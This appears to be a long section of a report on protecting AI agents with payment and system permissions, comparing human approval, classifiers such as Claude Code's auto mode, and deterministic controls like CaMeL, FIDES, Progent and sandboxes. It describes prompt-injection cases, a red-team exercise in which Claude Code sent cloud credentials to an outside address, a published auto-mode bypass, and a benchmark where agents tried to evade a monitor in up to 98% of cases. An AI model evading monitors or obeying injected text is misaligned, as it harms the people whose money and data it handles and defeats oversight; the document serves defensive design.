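The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the specified payees.

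An agent's approvals can also use dynamic linking, which ties each approval to a specific amount and payee. A clerk who approves a $40,000 payment to one account has authorised nothing else, whatever the assistant does next. But dynamic linking only guarantees that the money goes to the payee on the screen. If a thief has already changed the supplier's record, the clerk will see the thief's account number and may well approve the payment.

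The regulation also covers that earlier step. A payer who adds to or changes a list of trusted payees must authenticate again, and the bank may then skip strong authentication for payments to anyone on the list. A company's supplier file is much like this list, which supports ranking a change to the file above a payment. The company can't assume its bank will provide this protection, because the regulation lets authorities exempt dedicated corporate payment channels that are at least as secure.

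### What Chrome asks its user

Chrome's agent combines plan approval with approval of selected steps. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists the actions that it refers to the user:

| What Chrome does | When |
|---|---|
| Displays a plan and waits for the user to start the task | Before the task begins |
| Asks for permission | Before signing in with a saved password |
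| Aims to ask for confirmation | Before sending messages, changing the user's data, submitting forms, scheduling events, or opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |
| May ask the user to take over | To complete a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account |

Some of these requests are more dependable than others. Parker explains that Chrome checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, which is a deterministic control. But before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", which depends partly on a model recognising the action. If the model doesn't recognise a payment, the user isn't asked to approve it.

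Taking over from the agent is better than clicking "yes" because the user reads the amount and payee on the payment page itself rather than in the agent's summary, but this offers no protection if the page is fraudulent. Google warns that these safeguards guarantee nothing, holds the user responsible for unexpected purchases, and calls monitoring the task the most important protection. The testers' attention declined quickly, so users will probably find such monitoring hard to sustain.

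### The screen for a changed bank account

For the accounts-payable assistant, the accounting system should decide when to ask. The assistant can propose new bank details, but the system keeps the old ones on file until an authorised employee approves the change. It builds the approval screen from these facts:

| On the screen | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| Supplier's name, current account and date of the last payment to it | Supplier file and payment history |
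| New account number, with the last four digits hidden | The pending change itself |
| Whether the supplier's name matches the holder of the new account | The bank, if it offers this check |
| Sender's address, and whether it belongs to the registered contact | Mail server and supplier file |
| Recent changes to the supplier's contact details | The supplier file's change log |
| Money at stake, such as "$40,000 due on Friday" | Approved invoices and the payment schedule |

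One sentence above the table states the consequence: "If you approve, Friday's payment of $40,000 will go to an account this company has never paid." The screen omits the assistant's explanation. If the bank couldn't check the name, the screen shows that instead of leaving a blank. This check should become more common, since RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports that new EU rules will require payment providers to make it before a transfer.

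These facts can expose a clumsy fraud, but they can't confirm that the supplier has changed banks, since the email may come from the supplier's hacked mailbox. So the reviewer has to phone the supplier, using a number that the company had before the request arrived and that the assistant can't edit. The supplier reads out the new account number, and the reviewer types in the four hidden digits for the software to compare with the pending change. A reviewer in a hurry could copy the digits from the email instead, but they would have to deliberately skip the call, whereas they could click a simple "Approve" button without making that decision.

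"Reject" is the default, and the interface has no option to approve several changes at once or to always allow them. A separate button rejects the change and freezes the supplier's record for investigation, because Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. Approval covers one supplier and one account number, and the payment software checks both again before the next payment.

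If ten suppliers change banks in a month and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks take two and a half hours in total. Nearly all the requests will be genuine, so reviewers may still start approving them by habit. The company can measure this much as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a false change that the payment software will never act on. Even if reviewers catch the first 20 false changes, their true miss rate could plausibly be up to about 15%, by the rule of three. A small company will struggle to prove that its reviewers are reliable, so it should limit how much it can lose when one of them approves the wrong account.

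## Whether a probabilistic defence is enough to grant a consequential permission

Human reviewers, classifiers, critics and trained models all miss some attacks. A company that lets an agent pay, delete or publish under any of these safeguards knows that the safeguard will sometimes fail. People who work on agent security disagree about whether a low enough failure rate can justify granting the permission.

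### The case for granting it

No security measure works every time. Spam filters miss spam and banks' fraud checks miss fraud, but companies use both because the alternative is to give up email and cards. Giving up agents would likewise mean losing the work they can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to consider a year earlier. It reasons that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, and that there is more to lose by not using agents now that they can do more work.

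Organisations also give real authority to people who can be deceived. Fraudsters tricked Baltimore's accounts-payable staff into changing a vendor's bank details, but cities still employ accounts-payable clerks. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a human employee would have in the agent's position. If an agent resists deception at least as well as a clerk does, it is hard to justify giving it less authority.

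The usual alternative to a classifier is approval by a person, who is often tired and clicks "yes". In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers caught 13.6%. Willison (2026), a persistent critic of agent security, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but points out that it still let 11% through. Auto mode has also prevented some expensive mistakes at Anthropic. In one session, Claude queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, and auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

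Refusing a permission can increase the risk, because users who tire of being asked turn off the approval requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, so it checks commands that would otherwise run unchecked. The payroll software company Gusto adopted it because permission fatigue was leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

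### The case against

Attackers look for an attack that works and then reuse it. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding work, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100. They conclude that a probabilistic defence reduces the number of incidents but puts no limit on them. Newer models do much better. On another benchmark, Anthropic puts the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, which is still a fiftyfold increase.

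A low average success rate across attacks does not protect a company from an attacker who has found one that works. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code what looked like routine instructions. Claude Code followed them and sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from a trusted user, which makes them much harder for a model to resist than text in an email, so the 96% success rate does not apply to indirect injection.

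The comparison with employees is also weaker because many copies of the same agent are in use. A thief who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, who may have heard about the fraud. But an attack that works on one copy of an agent can work on many others, and sometimes on a competitor's product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a July 2026 demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. The same attack worked on Claude Code with three models and on OpenAI's Codex, with both tools in their automatic approval modes.

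The employee in OpenAI's comparison also works under a refund cap that software enforces. The comparison is a good argument for giving an agent limited authority, but not for giving it unlimited authority with only a classifier as a defence.

An attack success rate also measures only past attackers. Future attackers will have read about the defence and may have a better model to help them. Vendors improve their defences too. After Anthropic used Apollo Research's findings to strengthen auto mode, it was tested on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. But a company that grants a permission because of a measured rate has to keep checking that the rate still holds, and it bears the harm if the rate rises between checks.

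Agents can get around safeguards even without an attacker. Crosley describes EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks, each requiring an operation that a monitor forbids. Given three tries at each task, agents that knew about the monitor attempted to evade it in up to 98% of cases and succeeded in up to 88%, depending on the model. The tasks were built to create this conflict, so evasion should be rarer in ordinary work. But if an agent looks for another route after each refusal, a classifier's miss rate on single actions will understate how often forbidden operations get through.

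Critics of probabilistic defences usually prefer limits that ordinary software enforces. These limits don't require constant approvals. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, which confines what its commands can reach, permission prompts fell by 84%. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most systems for enforcing such limits only against fixed lists of attacks, the method that once made classifiers look strong. Rules may be harder to get around than classifiers, because rewording an attack doesn't change what a rule allows, but there is still little evidence for this.

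### What happened with auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or administrators had set a different default. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Administrators at large companies would get an email before the change reached them.

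Anthropic justified the August decision by saying that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It still recommended manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems. In March, it had written that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who already reviewed every action carefully might be worse off with it.

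The published figures cover only Claude Code. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but developers can usually restore a bad edit from version control, while an email can't be unsent after the recipient has read it. The public evidence for the October extension is therefore weaker than for the August one.

Even for Claude Code, Trajectory Labs' finding of zero successful attacks is weak evidence that the classifier works. In the same evaluation, the average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks bypassed and no added safeguards. If that average covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, it represents two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had only about two attacks to stop. The models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result.

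Twelve days after the August change, Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* an attack that worked up to 80% of the time in a small sample. While Claude Code was carrying out a routine request, a series of steps that each looked reasonable led it to run the attacker's code. Crosley reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version succeeded in three of five and four of five. Four successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, but even 28% would be alarming for an agent that holds payment credentials.

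Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the zero from Trajectory Labs, whose fixed set of test scenarios did not include this attack. Willison (2026) later agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions. The attacker had set up the agent's environment so that a sensible action did harm. The distinction matters for deciding which benchmark should have caught the attack, but a stolen credential does its owner the same harm in either case.

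In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A company therefore can't count on the agent to limit the damage after an attack succeeds.

According to Rehberger, whose account Crosley relays, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" rather than as a vulnerability to fix, because it regards isolation, not the best-effort classifier, as the security boundary. Rehberger thinks Anthropic sends a mixed message by publicising a 0% success rate and then treating a working attack as out of scope. Crosley thinks the reply was honest and the mistake was marketing the 0% figure, and would keep auto mode on while relying on isolation for security. In early September, Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves by itself. For example, it no longer approves attempts to fetch certain cloud credentials unless the user's settings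 mark them as expected. Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that this would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

Anthropic's position is consistent if auto mode replaces a tired human approver, which is the comparison it tested. Outperforming that approver is a good reason to let auto mode supervise permissions the agent already has, but not to grant permissions the company would have refused under manual approval.

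### What the UK's cyber agency advises

In the National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 post, David C argues that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, which organisations have to manage through design and operation because no product can remove it. His argument doesn't depend on any measured rate. The impact of an injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". Designers should therefore focus on deterministic safeguards that constrain actions, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

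The post also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Under this rule, an accounts-payable assistant that has just read a supplier's email could register the supplier's invoice and pass on a request to record new bank details, but it couldn't approve the payment or edit the company's supplier file, because the supplier isn't allowed to do either.

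This fits how finance departments already divide their work, and it gives a clear answer without anyone measuring a model. But it is strict, because an agent that reads one public web page should then have only a stranger's privileges, at least until it restarts with a clean context. Many useful tasks mix outside text with privileged actions, so the company would have to split them up or have something other than the model authorise each privileged step.

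### A rule for deciding

Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust a success rate. A company can make its decision depend less on that rate by working in this order:

1. Assume that an attacker fully controls the agent, and calculate the maximum loss. If the company could not bear it, enforce a limit or withhold the permission, however low the measured success rate.
2. Calculate the expected loss at both a low and a high published success rate, and compare it with what the permission is worth.
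3. If the answer changes between the two rates, tighten the limit until it doesn't.

The expected loss is the average yearly cost:

expected loss = attempts per year × success rate × loss per success

Suppose the accounts-payable assistant receives 200 malicious emails a year, and each successful attack costs $80,000, the total of the two diverted payments in the earlier example. A low estimate of the attack success rate is 0.1%, Anthropic's figure for single attempts against Opus 4.7. A high estimate is 12.8%, the rate the stronger automated attacker achieved against Fable 5.1 in coding with probes switched on.

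| | At 0.1% | At 12.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes per year | 0.2 | About 26 |
| Chance of at least one success, if attempts are independent | 18% | Almost 100% |
| Expected loss per year | $16,000 | About $2 million |

Both rates come from tests of the same company's models, but one is 128 times the other, and neither test involved an accounts-payable assistant. The number of attempts is also a guess, and it depends on the attacker, who will send more emails if the first ones work.

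Some permissions are not worth granting even at the low rate. Letting the assistant change suppliers' bank details by itself would save the company its phone checks, which take two and a half hours a month. At $50 an hour, that is $1,500 a year, against an expected loss of at least $16,000. The checks won't catch every fraud, but even if they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, they would prevent about $2,200 of loss at the low rate, which is more than they cost.

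If the checks did catch every fraud, the company could justify dropping them only if attacks succeeded less than about 0.01% of the time. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 32,000 independent attempts without a success. None of the published agent tests described above included nearly that many.

### Why the maximum loss needs its own ceiling

A company may be able to afford the average yearly loss but not the worst case. The $80,000 estimate is for a thief who changes one supplier's account number, but a thief who controls the assistant could change them all within minutes. Suppose the company pays its suppliers $1.2 million a month, and one success diverts a whole month's payments. At the low rate, the expected loss is $240,000 a year, but the company would lose nothing in most years and at least $1.2 million in roughly one year out of five. If it has $500,000 in reserve,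 one such year could put it out of business.

The maximum loss doesn't depend on the success rate, because it assumes that the attack has already succeeded:

maximum loss = most the agent can lose per week × weeks until someone notices

Without an enforced limit, a successful attack could take everything in the company's bank account. If the payment software allows no more than $10,000 a week in total to recently changed accounts, and six weeks pass before a supplier complains, the company loses at most $60,000 through those accounts, whichever model it uses and however skilled the attacker is.

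The possible loss from a successful attack is a firmer basis for design than the attack success rate, which depends on attackers the company has never met and on a model that the vendor may replace next month. The company can test a payment limit directly and run drills to measure how long it takes to notice a fraud. Its estimate of the loss can still be wrong, because the software may have a flaw, as in EchoLeak, or somebody may have overlooked another way to move money.

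The maximum loss is also a better guide to how much a determined thief will steal, because an email the thief has tested in advance may work close to 100% of the time, and the thief has every reason to take as much as the limits allow.

A limit can also settle a decision that the success rate leaves open. Suppose the company handles 12,000 invoices a year, and a clerk spends five minutes approving each one. Letting the assistant approve and pay them would save 1,000 hours, or $50,000. Suppose too that the 200 attempts are now false invoices, each costing $5,000 if it succeeds. The company could instead let the assistant pay only invoices under $500, which make up half of the total:

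| Permission | Value per year | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 12.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay any invoice | $50,000 | $1,000 | $128,000 |
| Pay invoices under $500 | $25,000 | Less than $100 | Less than $12,800 |

The unlimited permission is well worth granting at one rate but disastrous at the other. The limited permission is worth granting at both, so the company no longer has to know which rate is right. A thief might respond by sending many small invoices, so the payment software should also cap each supplier's monthly total.

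Average losses can't always be weighed against savings. If a company's AI assistant leaks suppliers' bank details, the suppliers bear much of the harm, which the company's savings don't offset, and no one can recall the data. Unless the people at risk have agreed to the risk, the company should treat this kind of loss as a reason to enforce a limit or withhold the permission, even when the average loss looks small.

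### Which permissions can rest on what

Classifiers and critics are enough by themselves when the company could accept what would happen if they failed completely. The table below applies that test to the accounts-payable assistant and to common office and coding agents. Where a permission is withheld, the agent can still prepare the action, but a person or a separate system has to authorise it.

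| Permission | Decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Match invoices to orders | Classifiers alone | Only if a separate check comes before payment, since matching is also a fraud control |
| Draft emails for a person to send | Classifiers alone | Nothing leaves the company until someone has read the draft |
| Edit files under version control | Classifiers alone | Only if the agent can't alter the history and no other system acts on the files before review |
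| Pay suppliers at accounts already on file | Enforced limit | Cap each payment and the monthly total, and keep the account numbers out of the agent's control |
| Send emails without review | Enforced limit | Fix the recipients and the wording, because nobody can recall a leak |
| Run shell commands | Enforced limit | Isolate the agent from credentials and restrict its network access, since harmless-looking commands can run an attacker's code |
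| Delete or overwrite records | Enforced limit | Keep a recoverable copy that the agent can't reach, and cap how many records it can change |
| Put a supplier's new bank details into effect | Withhold | One edit can divert every later payment, and the check costs little |
| Send confidential data to a recipient named in outside text | Withhold | The harm is irreversible and often falls on other people |
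| Permanently delete data or backups | Withhold | No later action can repair a mistake |
| Make high-stakes changes to production systems | Withhold | Anthropic recommends human review here even with auto mode on |
| Change access rights, spending limits or logs | Withhold | An attacker could remove the limits on which every other row depends |

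## Enforcing limits outside the model

Many of those permissions depend on an enforced limit, so something other than the model has to enforce it. The classic design is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It is software that stands between a program and whatever the program wants to use, and it has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every action, with no way around it.
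- The program it supervises can't alter it.
- It is small enough for people to verify.

The obvious place for an agent's monitor is the tool call, because every effect the agent has on the outside world goes through one (Shi, He et al., *Progent*, 2025).

Anderson's requirements also work as a checklist, as Narisetty and colleagues note. In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's own software displayed Copilot's answer, so a monitor on Copilot's tool calls would not have checked every action. An agent that can edit the settings file containing its spending cap can alter its own monitor. A critic model is far too large for anyone to verify what it will approve.

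In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described design principles that apply directly to agents. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing anything that no rule allows. Economy of mechanism means keeping the monitor that enforces these rules simple.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model gives every program and every piece of data a level of trust. A program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level, and it can't write to anything above its own level. Once the accounts-payable assistant opens an email, it is trusted no more than a stranger. The payment system and the supplier file have much higher levels, so the assistant can't make payments or change the file until it restarts. This is close to the rule that the National Cyber Security Centre's post recommends, and just as strict.

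CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are three attempts to get an invoice paid without giving up the protection.

### CaMeL

Suppose a clerk tells the assistant to match the invoice in a supplier's latest email to its order and pay it. The email contains a $40,000 invoice and a request to send the payment to a new account, which belongs to a thief. It also contains hidden instructions for the assistant to send the supplier list to an outside address. The supplier file still has the correct account number.

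CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the task between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the system, describes how the parts fit together. Applied to the invoice, they would work like this:

1. The planning model receives the clerk's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the invoice number, finds the order, compares the amounts and pays the account on file.
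2. The interpreter runs the program. When it fetches the email, it tags the text with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the invoice number and amount. The interpreter stores these values with tags that record their origin.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter gives the proposed call and the tags on its arguments to a policy, a small Python function that returns "allow" or "deny".

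The hidden text reaches only the second model. It may corrupt the extracted values, but it can't add a step that sends the supplier list, because the planning model has already written the program. The program also doesn't use the thief's account number, because it takes the number from the supplier file. If the planning model had written a program that takes the number from the email, the number's tag would show where it came from, and a suitable policy would block the payment.

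The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack messaging accounts, with 629 attack cases. In 2025 results cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

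### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model has to foresee every step. FIDES, a Microsoft system, lets the agent choose its steps one at a time and uses labels to decide which ones may go ahead. Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, then:

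label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ means the less permissive combination. Combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read x, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read y, then only Ben and Carl may read z, which combines x and y.

Software then applies two policies at the sinks. A consequential action may go ahead only if the agent decided on it using trusted data. Data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. With the supplier's email, this would happen:

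1. The clerk's request is trusted, so the agent's context starts out trusted.
2. The agent fetches the email. FIDES puts the untrusted text into a variable, so the agent can refer to it by name without reading it.
3. The agent has an isolated second model extract the invoice number. It can also ask that model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email contains an invoice, and read the answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into one bit.
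4. The agent proposes a payment. The policy allows it if the account number comes from the supplier file and blocks it if the number comes from the email.

The agent may also open the email itself. That makes its context untrusted, and the policy then blocks every payment it proposes.

The policy has to check the account number as well as the decision to pay. In this example the decision is trusted because the clerk asked for the payment, so a policy that checked only the decision would let the agent send the money to the thief.

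Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 and counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The zero depends partly on how they chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, which a company can't do for future attacks because it doesn't have a list of them.

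The policies also stopped a lot of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | No protection | Labels and policies alone | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the loss, except in travel, where GPT-4o often failed to use the variables properly. FIDES's travel score rose to 68% with o1, a stronger model. But many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid, so a stronger model can't complete them either.

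### Progent

Progent lets the agent read everything and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. For the supplier's invoice:

1. A model reads the clerk's request and writes the first rules. They let the assistant read this supplier's email, look up its order and its record, and make a payment.
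2. The assistant looks up the supplier's record. The model proposes a tighter rule that allows payments only to the account on file.
3. A solver, a program that can work out whether one set of rules allows anything another set forbids, confirms that the change only removes permissions. Progent applies it automatically.
4. The assistant reads the email. The hidden text may fool the model into proposing a rule that allows the thief's account. The solver detects that this adds a permission, so the change needs approval.

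If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, every change without approval satisfies:

A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

The guarantee depends on how strict the initial rules are. If the assistant reads the email before it looks up the supplier's record, the rules still allow a payment to any account, so the solver finds no violation. Progent lets an organisation prevent this with fixed rules that the model can't override, such as one that limits payments to a list of approved accounts.

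Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on completed tasks. In this test, Progent automatically approved every added permission, to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of the changes to its rules added permissions, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed those changes and the initial rules. Progent can also run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent.

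### What later tests found

The original results came from fixed lists of attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack they had written to fool the model that updates its rules. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, for both the agent and the rules, and ran everything three times:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
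| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the standard one, probably because the wording that disguised the harmful action also made the agent less likely to carry it out. This result is encouraging but limited, since it covers one handmade attack on one weak model. The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

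A broader test also gives grounds for optimism. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise each attack up to six times, with feedback only on whether the attack had worked. Against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the revised attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. PIGuard, an input classifier that had stopped every fixed attack, let through 28.0% of the revised ones. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

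With no defence, the standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and at most 63.9% of the time when the user named the action. A clerk who types "pay invoice 4471 to the account on file" is therefore easier for any defence to protect than one who types "deal with today's supplier mail". Under Progent, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request.

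The main weakness of these defenses is that they can stop an agent from completing harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan and follow some helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page that requires it to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of four models, so its attack success rate of zero doesn't show that it can protect a useful agent. Progent reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 53.3% to 6.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 51.7% to 25.0%, because it kept blocking tools the agent turned out to need.

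CaMeL could still be useful in an office despite these figures. Li and colleagues deliberately made every task unpredictable, while only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which rules out one way of getting past a block. A fixed plan suits paying a matched invoice, which takes the same steps every time, but not sorting out a disputed one.

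*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design that combines provenance with checks on each call's effects. The paper reports that the design reduced task completion by at most three percentage points in tests on eight benchmarks. An adaptive attack search failed against all 30 targets, though by the rule of three the true success rate could still be about 10%. The security proof applies to a stricter version than the one tested, because the tested version could restore some calls after proposing to block them.

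### Counting approvals as well as finished tasks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to deterministic controls. The "undefended" agent in a benchmark acts without asking for approval, but many real products ask before each consequential action. Labels can make most of those requests unnecessary, because the agent has to ask only when a policy would block the action.

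Their own agent, Prudentia, adds two things to FIDES. It receives the policies in advance, so it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving every action that follows from it. They compared four agents on AgentDojo, all using the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed for the tasks it completed | Tasks completed with no approval |
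|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policies alone | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Fewer requests should mean less fatigue. But Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would stop every harmful action, and the studies of human approval described earlier suggest that people miss some. Each decision also matters more with endorsement. In their example, endorsing an email with a ten-item to-do list lets the agent carry out all ten items without asking again. If someone endorsed a supplier's email, the accounts-payable assistant would treat the thief's account number as trusted data, so the company should switch endorsement off for anything that contains bank details.

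### Six patterns and what they give up

Companies can use the same ideas without adopting a research system. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They recommend building narrower agents, in which untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action. Their six patterns do this in different ways:

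| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Reacting to what it finds | Little, unless the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before reading outside text | Changing the plan | Alter the content of a step, such as the body of an email |
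| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Detailed answers and comparisons between documents | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Letting the planner read the text it is handling | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Handling anything the program didn't foresee | Alter the data that the program processes |
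| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details from the original request | Plant text in the data the reply is based on |

An accounts-payable system could combine several of these. A separate model could read each email and return only a category and an invoice number, and a fixed program could do the matching and payment. The system couldn't handle open-ended requests such as "sort out the problem with this supplier", but instructions in an email couldn't make it take any action that wasn't already in the program.

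### Sandboxes and limits on where data can go

A sandbox limits what an agent can do without tracking where data came from. The operating system restricts which files the agent can open and which other programs it can reach. These restrictions also apply to any program the agent starts, so splitting an attack into harmless-looking commands doesn't give it access to anything outside the sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat sandboxing as good practice for every agent, whichever design pattern it follows.

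A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. If the accounts-payable assistant has the bank's payment key in its working folder, an attacker who controls the assistant has the key too. The company can instead keep the key in a separate payment program that accepts an invoice number, looks up the amount and account itself, and sends the payment.

Network egress control limits where an agent can send data by routing all its connections through a proxy, which refuses any destination that isn't on an allowlist. Without this control, an agent that can read confidential files can send them to any server on the internet. But an allowlist doesn't control who receives the data at an approved destination. If the list includes a file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account there and receive the files. EchoLeak got past the browser's rule in a similar way, by sending data through an approved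 Microsoft service.

Chrome uses a system called Agent Origin Sets to apply a similar limit to websites. An origin is, roughly, one website. In the design Parker describes, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted site, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't show it to the model. An agent comparing prices for a user therefore couldn't carry data to a site unrelated to the task.

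The browser enforces the lists deterministically with ordinary software, but a variant of the User Alignment Critic decides which sites can be added, and those decisions aren't deterministic. The first version tracked only the read-writable list. The lists also don't protect against an attacker's text on a site the task needs, such as a review on the shop's own page.

Web addresses can also leak data, so Chrome has a deterministic check that restricts the addresses the model writes to known public ones. OpenAI's Safe Url looks for the same kind of leak in ChatGPT. When information from the conversation would reach a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the transfer.

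### What the labels miss

CaMeL and FIDES depend on somebody labelling the data correctly at the start. Narisetty and colleagues find that none of the systems they reviewed explains this step well enough. All of them treat whatever the user types as trusted, including text pasted from a stranger's email. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES, as deployed, also treats data as trusted when a developer forgets to label it.

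In the accounts-payable example, all three systems treated the supplier file as trusted. If a thief had already changed the file, its data would still come from a trusted source under CaMeL, carry a trusted label under FIDES and match Progent's rules. The receiving service therefore still has to make its own checks.

Labels can also miss cases where data affects a value only by determining which branch of a program runs. Suppose a program sets "approved" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. The value "yes" comes from the program, but the email determined it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) confirms that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a trusted label on such a value. It also describes how, in a version of CaMeL for several agents, untrusted data can steer a fixed plan from one branch to another. If the plan is to pay when the amounts match and to email the supplier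 when they don't, whoever writes the invoice can choose which action the agent takes.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* credits Garby and colleagues with finding the flaw in the interpreter. Their paper, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), sets out a mathematical language for building agents with a stronger guarantee. In that language, changing untrusted data can't affect any value that passes a test for being trusted.

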